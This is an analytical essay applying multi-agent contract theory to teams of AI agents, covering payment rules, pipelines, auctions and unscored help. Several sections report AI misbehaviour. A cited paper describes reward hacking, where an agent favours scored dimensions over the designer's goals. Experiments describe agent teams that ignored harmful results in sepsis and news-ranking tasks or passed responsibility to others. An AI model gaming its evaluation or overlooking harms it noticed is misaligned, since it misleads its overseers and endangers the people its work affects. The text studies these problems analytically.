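When agents are paid on the final result, an agent that others can easily replace needs a larger share, because the share is cᵢ/f(i | S∖i) and the denominator is the agent's marginal contribution. Market prices work the other way. Gul and Stacchetti show that an item's highest equilibrium price equals the total value that the market would lose without it, so an item that others can easily replace has a low price.

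If effort costs each of the two bug-fixers 0.3 instead of 0.2, an agent working alone still adds 0.5 to the chance of success but needs a share of 0.6, so its expected pay is 0.3. An agent working alongside the other adds only 0.25, which is worth half as much to the developer. It needs a share of 1.2, so its expected pay is three times as high, at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9.

In the model of Castiglioni and colleagues, component scores let the developer treat the expected payment for an agent's effort as an ordinary price, because it doesn't depend on who else works. In the pass-or-fail case, this price is cp/(p − q). It exists only because the score responds to effort, and it grows without limit as q approaches p.

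### Additive projects under the two payment rules

Final-result shares are also independent of the rest of the team if and only if f is additive. If effort is costly and agent i needs the same share in every team, its marginal contribution must also be the same in every team. If this holds for every agent, the value of any team built one agent at a time is the sum of these fixed contributions, so f is additive.

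Gross substitutes does not make separate payments sufficient. With two agents, the condition requires only diminishing returns. The bug-fixers satisfy it, yet each needs twice the share when the other works. Even with weighted matroid rank functions, an agent's share stays the same only across teams without redundant members.

Even with additive contributions, shares of the total tie the hiring decisions together. Suppose a team produces an expected value of V and its members have a total share of A. Adding an agent that contributes v and needs a share of s changes the developer's profit by

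(1 − A − s)v − sV.

The last term is the new agent's share of what the others produce. An agent with the same share therefore costs more in a bigger project, and the developer can't judge the agent without knowing who else is on the team. This is why choosing the team is NP-hard even when f is additive.

The three agents in the previous section's number puzzle show how much profit the developer can lose this way. They add 3/16, 5/16 and 6/16 to the project's expected value, and each agent's cost is the square of what it adds. If the developer pays agents shares of the final result, the most profitable team is the first two agents, which earns the developer 0.25. Adding the third would reduce the profit to about 0.11.

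Now suppose each agent builds its own plug-in, which never works without effort, and the developer can test each plug-in separately. Each agent's expected bonus then equals its cost, so the developer should hire every agent that adds more than it costs. The third agent adds 0.375 and costs about 0.14, so it is worth hiring, as are the other two. Together the three add 0.875 and cost about 0.27, which leaves the developer with 0.60.

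With 30 agents, the developer would need only 30 such comparisons. If careless work sometimes passed, the developer would compare each agent's contribution with cp/(p − q) instead of c, still one agent at a time. The reward function is additive under both payment rules, so the difference in difficulty comes entirely from what the developer can measure.

### Two meanings of "substitutes"

In *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, Mookherjee (1984) derived necessary and sufficient conditions under which a principal should pay each agent independently. The paper also examined how the principal's payoff depends on the correlation between the random parts of the agents' outputs.

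The survey by Fleckinger and colleagues associates independent pay with agents whose production and information are independent. It associates substitutes with relative pay, which rewards an agent for doing better than its peers. The survey uses "substitutes" in a different sense, so this need not conflict with paying the bug-fixers separately. In its example, two retailers sell different products made by the same company. If customers see the products as substitutes, one retailer's effort to promote its product takes sales from the other and lowers the other's measured performance.

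The bug-fixers are substitutes in a different way. A second working fix adds little value to the project, but neither agent's effort affects whether the other's fix works. The gross substitutes condition describes only this overlap in value. An f can satisfy it whether the scores are independent, the scores rise and fall together, or the agents can sabotage each other's work, so a developer has to check separately that the scores are independent.

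### Paying two agents when only one should work

Even good component scores can lead a developer to pay for too much effort. If both bug-fixers work at a cost of 0.3 each, the project succeeds with probability 0.75 and the surplus is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. If only one works, the surplus is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so one of them should stay idle. (*Multi-Agent Contracts* has nearly the same example, with a cost of 0.25.)

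Suppose the developer pays each agent its *stand-alone value*, which is what its success would be worth if nobody else were working. Here that means a bonus of 1 whenever the agent's own fix works. Each agent expects to earn 0.5 by working, which is more than its cost, so both work. The developer then expects to pay a total of 1 for a project with an expected value of 0.75.

Alternatively, the developer could pay an agent for what its success adds, which is 1 if the other agent's fix fails and nothing if it succeeds. If the other agent works, an agent expects to earn 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from working, which is less than its cost, so it stays idle. If the other agent is idle, it expects 0.5 and works. Exactly one agent therefore works in a pure Nash equilibrium.

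| Payment for a working fix | Who works | Surplus | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, offered to both | Both | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.6, offered to both | Both | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 if the other fix fails, offered to both | One | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.6, offered to one agent | One | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second row pays both agents the smallest bonus that induces effort, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The developer does best by offering this bonus to only one agent, but it can only work this out if it knows that the fixes overlap. It can't learn that from either agent's success rate, because each fix works half the time whether or not the other agent is trying. When effort cost 0.2, it was worth paying both agents, even though the success rates and the overlap were the same. The developer can use an informative score to get an agent to work, but it needs to know f to decide whose work is worth paying for.

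If the developer pays each agent its marginal contribution, the best team is an equilibrium for any f, even one that violates gross substitutes. An agent's expected gain from working is f(i | S) − cᵢ, which is how much its work changes the surplus, so no agent can gain by joining or leaving the best team. Diminishing returns make the scheme affordable, because the marginal contributions then add up to at most f(S). With complements they can add up to more. If a repair and a test are worth 0.8 together and nothing separately, each has a marginal contribution of 0.8, and the developer would have to pay 1.6 in total.

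The agents may also settle on a worse equilibrium. If both bug-fixers choose at random and each works with probability 0.8, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and the expected surplus is only 0.16. Or the wrong agent may do the work. If the second agent's cost falls to 0.26, it should work instead of the first, for a surplus of 0.24. But if the first is already working, the second expects only 0.25 from working, which is less than its cost, so it stays idle.

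### Choosing the team at fixed prices

Gross substitutes helps the developer choose whom to pay, and it helps more when the developer has component scores than when it pays on the final result. If the scores are independent and each agent either works or shirks, the developer chooses a team the way a shopper chooses goods at fixed prices, and under gross substitutes the greedy procedure finds the best team exactly. If the developer instead pays agents shares of the final result, finding the best team is NP-hard even under gross substitutes.

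Gul and Stacchetti also help explain why fixed prices help. Under gross substitutes, a shopper can improve any basket that isn't the best by adding one item, removing one, or swapping one for another. A developer with 30 agents, 15 of them at work, can therefore tell whether it has the best team by checking 15 additions, 15 removals and 225 swaps. The two bug-fixers with different costs got stuck because improving their situation takes a swap, which neither agent can make alone but the developer can make by offering the bonus to the cheaper one.

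Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee this. In the earlier example, two quick checks each give a 0.3 chance of success, or 0.5 together, while a thorough check gives 0.6 and the quick checks add nothing to it. Suppose a different agent does each check, and the developer expects to pay 0.1 for each quick check and 0.28 for the thorough one. The developer keeps 0.3 with the two quick checks and 0.32 with the thorough check alone. If it starts with the two quick checks, dropping one leaves 0.2, adding the thorough check leaves 0.12, and swapping one quick check for the thorough check leaves 0.22. A developer that considered only these single changes would therefore keep the quick checks, even though replacing both with the thorough check would leave it better off.

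Even the bug-fixing project usually violates gross substitutes once a third agent joins. Suppose three agents try independent fixes that work with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The test splits the agents into a single agent and a pair in each of the three possible ways, then adds the values of f for the two parts. The totals are 1.1, 1.34 and 1.4. To pass, f would need the two highest totals to tie, so it fails, even though each agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. If all three fixes were equally likely to work, f would pass.

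*Multi-Agent Contracts* cites work by Yuval Emek and Michal Feldman on projects that succeed whenever at least one agent does. They found a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) for these projects, so a developer can still find a nearly optimal team efficiently, even when it can pay only on the final result.

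## Pipelines whose stages depend on each other

Two attempts to fix the same bug are substitutes because the project needs only one of them to work. But when agents handle successive stages, such as writing code and packaging it, the customer gets correct code only if every stage succeeds. These agents are complements, which the gross substitutes condition excludes.

### How the quality of stages combines

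Real pipelines don't always fit into one category. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) divided a budget among four stages of a coding pipeline: planning a program, breaking it into parts, writing it and refining it. Before each task, a language model estimated how each stage's quality would rise with spending, using the formula a(1 − e^(−bx)), where x is the money spent on the stage, a is the most quality the stage can contribute and b is how quickly the contribution approaches a.

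An algorithm then chose the split that maximised either the sum of these qualities (the additive version) or the product of the terms 1 − ae^(−bx) (the multiplicative version). In the multiplicative version, a weak stage scaled down the whole result. A stage that received no money still contributed a factor of 1 − a, so the algorithm could skip stages that mattered little.

The test used 150 programming problems. With half of what the pipeline would have spent without a limit, the multiplicative version kept 94.4% of the unlimited score and the additive version 92.0%. With 80%, the additive version was slightly ahead, at 98.1% against 97.5%. The multiplicative version did best on hard problems with the smaller budget, where its average score was 0.130 against 0.123. This is weak evidence for complements when money is tight, because the differences are small and the experiment compared ways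 of splitting a budget without measuring how the stages' qualities combined.

Some stages in the same pipeline are probably partly substitutes. The refining stage criticises and revises the program up to three times, so it can repair mistakes that a more careful writing stage would have avoided. On medium and hard problems with the smaller budget, both versions gave the refining stage 60% to 66% of the money.

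*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every step of a job must be completed. If an AI system does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last output, the chain's probability of success is the product of the steps' success probabilities. In the paper's example, three steps have success rates of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so an attempt succeeds about a quarter of the time. Each check takes the person 4 units of time and the system retries until it succeeds, so the expected time is 15.6 units. Having a person do the first two steps would take 35.4 units, so chaining is worthwhile even though the system usually fails at the middle step.

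Their data on AI use fit this model. AI tends to do consecutive steps, and people are more likely to give it a particular kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. These patterns suggest that adjacent steps depend on each other, but they don't measure how the probabilities combine.

Several attempts at the same step are substitutes for one another, while different steps are complements. A pipeline with several agents at each stage can therefore have both kinds of dependence.

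### Two stages that must both succeed

Suppose a project has two stages and fails if either one fails. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.9 if its agent works and 0.5 if it shirks, independently of the other stage, and effort costs each agent 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.81 if both agents work, 0.45 if one works and 0.25 if neither does. An agent's effort raises the probability of success by 0.36 if the other agent works, but by only 0.2 if the other shirks.

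To keep both agents working with shares of the final result, the developer must offer each one 0.1/0.36, or about 0.278. Each agent collects its share with probability 0.81, so the two shares cost 0.45 in expectation. Each agent has the same cost and success rates as the coder in the earlier example, so its component payment is again 0.25, with an expected cost of 0.225, or 0.45 for both agents. The developer keeps 0.36 under either scheme.

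When independent stages must all succeed, final-result shares have the same expected cost as component payments, however many stages there are. Let P be the probability that all the other stages succeed. An agent's effort raises the project's chance of success from qP to pP, so the agent needs a share of c/((p − q)P), which it collects with probability pP. The P cancels, leaving an expected cost of cp/(p − q), the same as for a component payment. The two bug-fixers, by contrast, cost three times as much under final-result shares as under component payments.

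The payment rules still differ in which other equilibria they allow. With shares of 0.278, both agents shirking is also an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone raises the chance of success by 0.2 and its share of that gain is worth about 0.056, less than its cost of 0.1. If both shirk, the developer keeps 0.11, less than the 0.25 it would get by paying nobody.

Slightly larger shares don't solve the problem. At a share of 0.3, an agent works only if it thinks the other is at least five-sixths likely to work. With component payments, an agent's decision to work still doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do.

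Feldman explains why every set of final-result shares has at least one pure equilibrium. For a set S of working agents, define

φ(S) = f(S) − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ,

where the sum runs over the agents in S. When one agent changes its choice, φ changes by that agent's gain divided by its share. No agent can therefore gain by deviating from the set with the highest φ. In the two-stage example, φ is 0.09 when both agents work and 0.25 when neither does, so the equilibrium this argument finds is the one the developer doesn't want.

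### Unequal pay for identical agents

If the developer pays agents shares of the final result, it can rule out that equilibrium only by making at least one agent willing to work alone. This takes a share of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, or slightly more to break the tie. The other agent can then count on the first one working, so a share just above 0.278 is enough to make it work too. Together the shares cost the developer about 0.63 instead of 0.45. Giving both agents 0.5 would also rule out shirking, but would leave the developer with nothing.

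Even with the unequal shares, the developer keeps 0.18, less than the 0.25 it would get by paying nobody. If it can't rely on the agents to settle on the better equilibrium, it should use component payments here or not pay for effort.

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) showed that a principal may have to reward identical agents differently even when it wants all of them to work. It has to give every agent a different reward if and only if the project has increasing returns to scale. In a pipeline with three stages like these and an effort cost of 0.05, the smallest shares that rule out shirking are about 0.5, 0.278 and 0.154. The first agent's share must make it willing to work even if no one else does, the second's must be enough if only the first agent works, and the third's must be enough if both of the others work.

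Winter also found that negligible differences between agents can lead to large differences in pay. In the two-stage example, it is cheapest to give the larger share to the agent with the lower cost, so a tiny difference in cost decides who gets 0.5 and who gets 0.278.

Larger differences can have the opposite effect. If the two agents' costs are 0.05 and 0.09, the lower-cost agent needs a share of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 to work alone, and the other needs 0.09/0.36 = 0.25 to join it, so they receive equal shares. In *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023) identify when equal pay is optimal for agents who differ, again for a principal that wants the only equilibrium to be the one in which everyone works. They find that making the agents' productivity more unequal can widen or narrow the gap in their pay.

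Unequal shares can't always rule out shirking. If a careless stage always fails, an agent that works while the others shirk adds nothing, so no share of the final result makes its effort worthwhile. A component payment of c/p still makes that effort worthwhile.

### Choosing a team of complements

When every stage must succeed, the developer can quickly work out which agents to pay. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues, 2023) credits an algorithm for these "AND networks" to Moshe Babaioff and colleagues, who studied them in 2006. The cancellation above helps explain why the problem is easy. Each working agent's expected pay is cp/(p − q) whoever else works, so the developer's profit is f(S) minus a fixed amount for each working agent, and fast methods exist for maximising this when f is supermodular. With identical stages, the best choice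 is always to pay everyone or nobody. In the two-stage example, the developer keeps 0.25 with no agent working, 0.225 with one and 0.36 with two.

Finding the best contract becomes much harder when a project has both stages that must all succeed and alternative routes to completion. Such a project can be modeled as a network in which each agent is responsible for one link, and the project succeeds if the working links form a path from start to finish. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) restates a proof by Babaioff's group that finding the best contract for these networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. A method for finding the best contract could also be used to compute the network's chance of success, which is already a very hard problem.

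Finding a profitable team can also be hard when the agents are only complements. In one of Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues' examples, some pairs of agents are linked, and each linked pair adds the same amount to the chance of success if both agents work. An agent with two working partners then needs half the share of an agent with only one. The cheapest teams are those whose members are all linked to one another, and finding a large group of this kind in a network is a well-known hard problem. The proof constructs instances where the developer can make a profit only if a large enough group exists. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best profit, however small, would therefore detect whether such a group exists, so there is no such algorithm unless P = NP.

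That is less serious than it sounds, because the profit at stake in those instances can be as small as about 1/n² of the project's value for n agents, or roughly a thousandth with 30 agents. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for linked agents with equal costs. Its profit falls short of the best possible by no more than a chosen fraction of the project's value, such as 1%, and that fraction can be set as small as desired. Their paper left open whether a similar method exists for all supermodular functions.

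A developer that can score each agent separately avoids much of this difficulty, because Castiglioni and colleagues' fast algorithm covers increasing returns in general, not just stages that must all succeed.

If the developer pays on the final result and each agent has several actions, the problem is hard even with two agents. Ezra and colleagues prove that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit for supermodular f, unless P = NP. The difficulty lies in choosing the shares, since the best equilibrium for given shares is easy to find. One can start with the agents taking all their actions, then let each agent in turn drop whatever isn't worth its cost. With complements, dropping an action never makes another more valuable, so no dropped action becomes worthwhile again. The process ends at the equilibrium with the most actions, which is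 the best one for the developer.

The obstacle is the number of pairs of shares to consider. If one agent's share stays fixed while the other's rises, the best equilibrium changes at most once for each action. But if the developer raises one share while lowering the other, the agents can go through a very large number of combinations of actions. However, Ezra and colleagues give an exact algorithm that is fast when the number of critical contracts is small.

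### Equilibria with chance or a coordinator

The developer might hope to do better by letting agents randomise or by coordinating them. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of equilibrium. In a *mixed* equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. In a *correlated* equilibrium, a coordinator draws a plan at random and tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. A *coarse-correlated* equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by committing to a fixed action before it hears its part. Agents that learn from repeated play can end up in this last kind of equilibrium.

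When the agents' efforts are complements and each agent either works or shirks, none of these gives the developer more than the best pure equilibrium. When each agent has several actions, correlated equilibria still give the developer no more than that, but coarse-correlated equilibria can give more by an arbitrarily large factor.

These comparisons concern the best equilibrium of each kind. For submodular f, Dütting and colleagues also extend the earlier constant-factor guarantee from every pure equilibrium to every coarse-correlated equilibrium. Paying shares of the final result can't provide such a guarantee for complements in general, because when a careless stage always fails, no choice of shares rules out an equilibrium in which agents shirk.

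### When a stage depends on its input

So far, each stage's score has depended only on its own agent's effort. In practice, the second agent usually works on the first agent's output, and if that output is faulty, the second agent may fail even when it works carefully. Suppose the second stage in the example can pass only if the first stage's output is correct. When both agents work, the second stage then passes with probability 0.81 instead of 0.9, and some of its failures are the first agent's fault.

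To deal with this, the developer can check the first agent's output, start the second agent only if that output passes, and pay the second agent only if its own output also passes. The second agent then knows that its input is correct, so a bonus of 0.25 is enough whatever the first agent did. It runs only 90% of the time, which lowers its expected pay from 0.225 to 0.2025. Total expected pay for the two agents falls from 0.45 to 0.4275, partly because the second agent never spends effort on faulty input.

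The check also improves payment by shares of the final result. After a pass, the second agent works for a share just above 0.25. The first agent can count on this, so it works for a share just above 0.278. The total cost is again about 0.4275, and both agents shirking is no longer an equilibrium. A reliable check between the stages therefore lets the developer solve the coordination problem under either payment rule.

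If both agents must commit their effort before the first result is known, the developer can give the first agent a component payment and give the second a bonus of 0.278 if both outputs pass. The total cost is 0.45. The second agent's incentive depends on the first one working, but the first agent's component payment gives it a reason to work whether or not the second does.

All of this requires a good check. Suppose the check catches only half of the first stage's faulty outputs. Careful work then passes 95% of the time and careless work 75%, so the first agent's bonus must rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and its expected pay more than doubles to 0.475. The second agent will also receive some faulty inputs, so its willingness to work hard again depends on what it believes about the first agent.

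### Selling the work from stage to stage

The developer could let the next agent decide what each stage's work is worth instead of checking every stage itself. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has agents bid for a partly finished task. The winner buys it, does its own part and sells the result to the next agent in another auction. Each agent's profit is its resale price minus its purchase price and its computing cost. The last agent receives the reward for the finished task instead of a resale price.

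In the two-stage example, suppose the developer pays 1 for a successful result, several equally capable agents compete at each stage, and buyers can recognise faulty work. A correct first-stage output is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to a second-stage agent, and a faulty one is worth nothing. The first-stage agent expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 if it works and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it shirks, before subtracting what it paid for the task, so it chooses to work. Competition pushes the price of the original task up to 0.62, which goes to the developer.

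This is far more than the 0.3825 the developer keeps when it runs the checks and pays the bonuses itself. The auction brings in more because agents pay before they know whether they will succeed. A first-stage agent whose output is faulty loses the 0.62 it paid, plus its effort cost. Limited liability rules out such contracts, so the auction has this advantage only if the agents, or the companies behind them, can bear these losses.

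The buyers also have to be able to judge the work. If correct and faulty outputs sell for the same price, the first agent gains nothing by being careful. The job of scoring each stage therefore passes from the developer to the buyers.

Gemp and colleagues build on an earlier proof that auctions of this kind can lead to the best overall outcome if every agent competes against an exact copy of itself. They object that exact copies bid away all their profit and so have no reason to take part. They therefore tested markets where competing agents differ slightly.

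In the simplest experiment, simulated agents translated between pairs of languages, and a completed task earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With only one agent for each language pair, there was often just one possible buyer. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, that buyer learned to offer almost nothing. The agents before it couldn't cover their costs and dropped out, followed by those at earlier stages, until the whole market collapsed.

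Two other auction rules didn't help. In one, the buyer paid the second-highest bid while the seller received the highest. With a single buyer, the second-highest bid was zero, so the platform had to cover the seller's payment, which reached $0.88 at one point in the network. In the other, the seller also received the second-highest bid, so it earned nothing. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the market. Two agents per language pair were enough for two of the four bidding methods, and four agents were enough for all of them.

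The results with language models were mixed. In a simulated news market, agents searched separate collections of documents and a sales agent wrote the final answer. The market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks, while a single controlling agent using the same model succeeded on 48.4%. A controller with a stronger model reached 78.8% but cost about ten times as much as the market. With a different bidding method, the market succeeded on only 40% of tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the market did about as well as the controller with the same model (85.0% and 84.8%), but it cost about eight times as much, counting the model that assessed the agents for each auction.

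On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the auction also decided when to stop. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked or refined them, and a submitter could end the process by outbidding the other agents and handing in the current answer. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a controller that used a similar number of refinements.

None of these experiments tested hidden effort. The language models stayed fixed and only the small networks that set the bids learned, so no agent could save money by doing its own part less carefully. The experiments showed that a market can choose which agent should act next and when to stop. The method handles only one agent at a time, assumes that agents consider only their next sale, and hasn't been tested against agents that collude. A developer with one coder and one tester would have only one buyer for the coder's work,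 and the translation market collapsed in that situation.

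## Help, checking and other work that no component score records

Component payments don't reward unscored work, such as the coder's warning to the tester about weak spots. Suppose the coder can put that warning in a clear hand-off note at an extra cost of 0.05. The note doesn't affect the coder's own acceptance checks, but it raises a careful tester's chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.9. A coder that earns only its component bonus would lose 0.05 by writing the note, so it doesn't write one. If the developer also pays the coder 0.25 whenever the tester passes, the note raises the coder's expected pay by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which just covers its cost.

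Paying for the note this way is expensive. With the note, the tester passes 90% of the time, so the coder's expected extra pay is 0.225 for work that costs it 0.05. Most of the difference is rent, because the tester would usually have passed without the note.

Whether the developer should pay this much depends on how the note affects the tester's incentives. Suppose the project is worth 1 if both agents pass and nothing otherwise, and careful work costs each agent 0.1. If a careless tester passes half the time with or without the note, the note makes careful testing easier to tell from careless testing. The tester's bonus can then fall from 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the developer's profit rises from 0.055 to 0.135. But if the note helps a careless tester just as much as a careful one, raising the careless tester's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.5, the bonus stays at 0.25 and the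 developer's profit falls from 0.23 to 0.135. The developer then does better without the note, even though it adds 0.18 to the project's value and costs 0.05.

### When agents should help each other

*Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) studies agents who choose both how hard to work on their own task and how much to help others with theirs. The principal's pay scheme determines whether they specialize or work as a team. The paper gives a sufficient condition for teamwork to be best, and finds that the principal wants either a clear division of labor or a substantial amount of teamwork, but not a little help. The coder's note is similarly all-or-nothing. A payment of 0.1 on the tester's success would be worth only 0.02 to the coder, so the developer would pay it and still get no note.

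A working paper from the same year, Itoh's *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explains why a principal might want help despite free riding. Two agents can each work on two tasks, and each agent's pay depends on the results of both. When agent A starts helping with B's task, B works less, because A's work partly replaces B's. But the principal can also pay B less for the lower effort, and A's first bit of help costs almost nothing. Itoh proved that the saving outweighs the free riding, so the principal should make both agents responsible for both tasks.

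Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reached the opposite conclusion, that each task should have just one agent responsible for it. The results differ mainly because of how the models treat the cost of effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cost depends on an agent's total effort, so even a little help is costly for an agent that is already busy. In Itoh's model, each activity has its own cost, and the first bit of effort on it costs almost nothing.

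AI agents can fit either description. If a vendor pays by the token, a note costs the same however long the agent spent on the code, which is closer to Itoh's case. If the agent has a fixed token limit, every token it spends on the note is one it can't spend on the code, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case. Itoh's proof doesn't carry over exactly even when the vendor pays by the token, because the first token spent on the note already costs money.

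Itoh's result also assumes that luck affects the two tasks independently. He found that when the scores rise and fall together strongly enough, the principal should stop encouraging help and pay each agent based on how its score compares with the other's, keeping the agents apart so that neither can mislead the other.

### Effort moves towards what the score records

A bonus can also lead the agent to do less unscored work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the skills on the test.

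In their model an agent chooses an amount of measured work and an amount of unmeasured work. Another unit of measured work is worth B₁ to the principal, and another unit of unmeasured work is worth B₂. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for measured work is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂,

where C is the agent's cost and the subscripts denote second derivatives. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work, so the principal pays for what measured work adds minus the value of what it displaces. If both kinds are worth 1 a unit and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the rate should be 0.5. If unmeasured work is worth 3 a unit, the rate should be −0.5, and the principal would rather discourage the work it can measure. The rate exceeds B₁ when the two kinds of work go together, as when careful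 coding makes the note easier to write.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a fixed wage is best when work is worthless without its unmeasured part and the agent can shift effort freely between that part and the measured one. Any bonus would draw all the effort to the measured part. They warn that rewarding individual projects is dangerous when people also contribute to a team effort that is hard to assess.

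This is a serious objection to component payments, but it assumes that the agent does some work without a bonus. In their model, workers enjoy work up to a certain amount. The coder in the example writes no note without pay, so the developer would lose the careful code and gain nothing by removing its bonus. The objection is stronger for an AI model whose training has given it a habit of writing notes, if a bonus for passing checks would weaken that habit.

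They also suggest dividing jobs by how easily the principal can measure them. A developer could pay the coder strong bonuses and have a separate agent write the notes for a flat fee. But the coder would still have to tell the second agent which parts of the code were weak, and nobody scores that message either.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to reward hacking, where an AI system gets high scores without doing what its designer wanted. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score, rather than the designer's actual goal, drives the agent's behavior. The agent gives each dimension a weight of (1 − λ)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the dimension's true importance, and adds λrᵢ if the dimension is scored, where rᵢ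 is its weight in the score. The agent therefore puts too little effort into unscored dimensions.

Some of Wang and Huang's assumptions fit better than others, though they present them all as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. Under the fixed budget, the agent can misdirect effort but can't withhold it, whereas a vendor that pays for its own tokens can do both. The assumption that no evaluation covers everything is reasonable for most software, though it can fail for a small program with a complete formal specification. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the loss is smaller if scored and unscored quality tend to improve together.

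They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own evaluation. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and fifty create at least 1,275. An evaluator that could score three dimensions per tool would cover 55% of them with ten tools and 12% with fifty. The same arithmetic applies to hand-offs between pairs of agents, although Wang and Huang leave teams to future work.

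Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking then grows without bound doesn't follow from their model. If the evaluation covered nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor of 1 − λ, and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and scored dimensions get twice the weight of unscored ones. The loss peaks at just under 6% of the possible value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, then falls towards zero as coverage shrinks further. The loss keeps growing only if the remaining scores carry more weight as they become fewer. Wang and Huang report no experiments that would show which case is more common.

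### Checks that belong to nobody

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on unscored work in AI teams. It compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Anthropic models in turn. The manager split a program into eight modules and gave one to each coder, and the coders had no direct contact with one another.

In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. With three of the models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59, 36 and 35 percentage points. With the other two, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

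In another task the program recommended 50 news articles from a set that was half misinformation, and avoiding misinformation conflicted with attracting views. Teams scored 3 points lower on safety with one model and 12 to 17 points lower with the other four. The model with the 3-point gap had the largest gap on the sepsis task, so a developer can't predict a team's behavior on one task from its behavior on another.

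To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams were less likely to do these things, and some agents that saw a problem ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should deal with it. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Statistically, the three behaviors accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap, and the news figure was not significant.

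Srinivasan and colleagues then tried naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit any module, and having the manager publish a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 12 |
| Group chat | 13 | 4 |
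| Safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety specification | 15 | 5 |
| Lead and specification | 32 | 9 |

The lead and the specification together were the most reliable remedy. The lead alone did not measurably help on the news task. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program, and it probably worked by making coders more cautious within their own modules. Group chat helped with some models but not others. Peer review was unreliable even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, making one coder responsible for safety usually closed the gap, but telling all eight that each was personally responsible did not. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule of one agent per task.

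A third set of tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results for one older model. With that model, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics scores above the single agent's. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already found across 12 tasks that teams behaved less ethically than single models.

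These experiments are better evidence about dividing up work than about pay, because the agents weren't paid. The safety scores also partly reflect a choice between conflicting goals, since a program that treats fewer patients misses cases but also saves money. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing and fixing, so the 84% isn't a causal estimate. Still, component payments divide a project the same way the manager did, and they would give each coder a financial reason to stay within its own module.

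A safety lead also makes component scores harder to use. If the lead may repair any module, a coder's module can pass its checks because of the lead's work, so the module's score no longer reflects only the coder's effort.

### What it costs to fill the gap

The developer can tie some of the coder's pay to the final result. In the example, a bonus of 0.25 for passing the coder's own checks plus 0.25 for the tester's success has an expected cost of 0.45. A single payment of 0.326 when both agents pass would also get the coder to do careful work and write the note, but its expected cost would be 0.264, because the coder loses all of it if either agent fails. If the coder does both tasks, its expected gain is 0.81 × 0.326 − 0.15, or about 0.114. If it does neither, the project succeeds with probability 0.35, and the coder's expected gain is the same.

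But a coder that expects a careless tester then does careless work too, as it does when agents are paid shares of the final result. Keeping the component bonus and adding a payment for the tester's success protects the quality of the code, but the coder still won't write a note if it expects the tester not to use it. Kambhampati's results support a similar mix of individual and team pay, for a different reason.

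Paying agents shares of the final result also becomes unaffordable when many agents each help a little. If eight coders could each write a note that added 0.02 to the project's chance of success at a cost of 0.005, each would need a share of 0.25. The developer would have to promise them twice the value of the project for notes that cost 0.04 in total.

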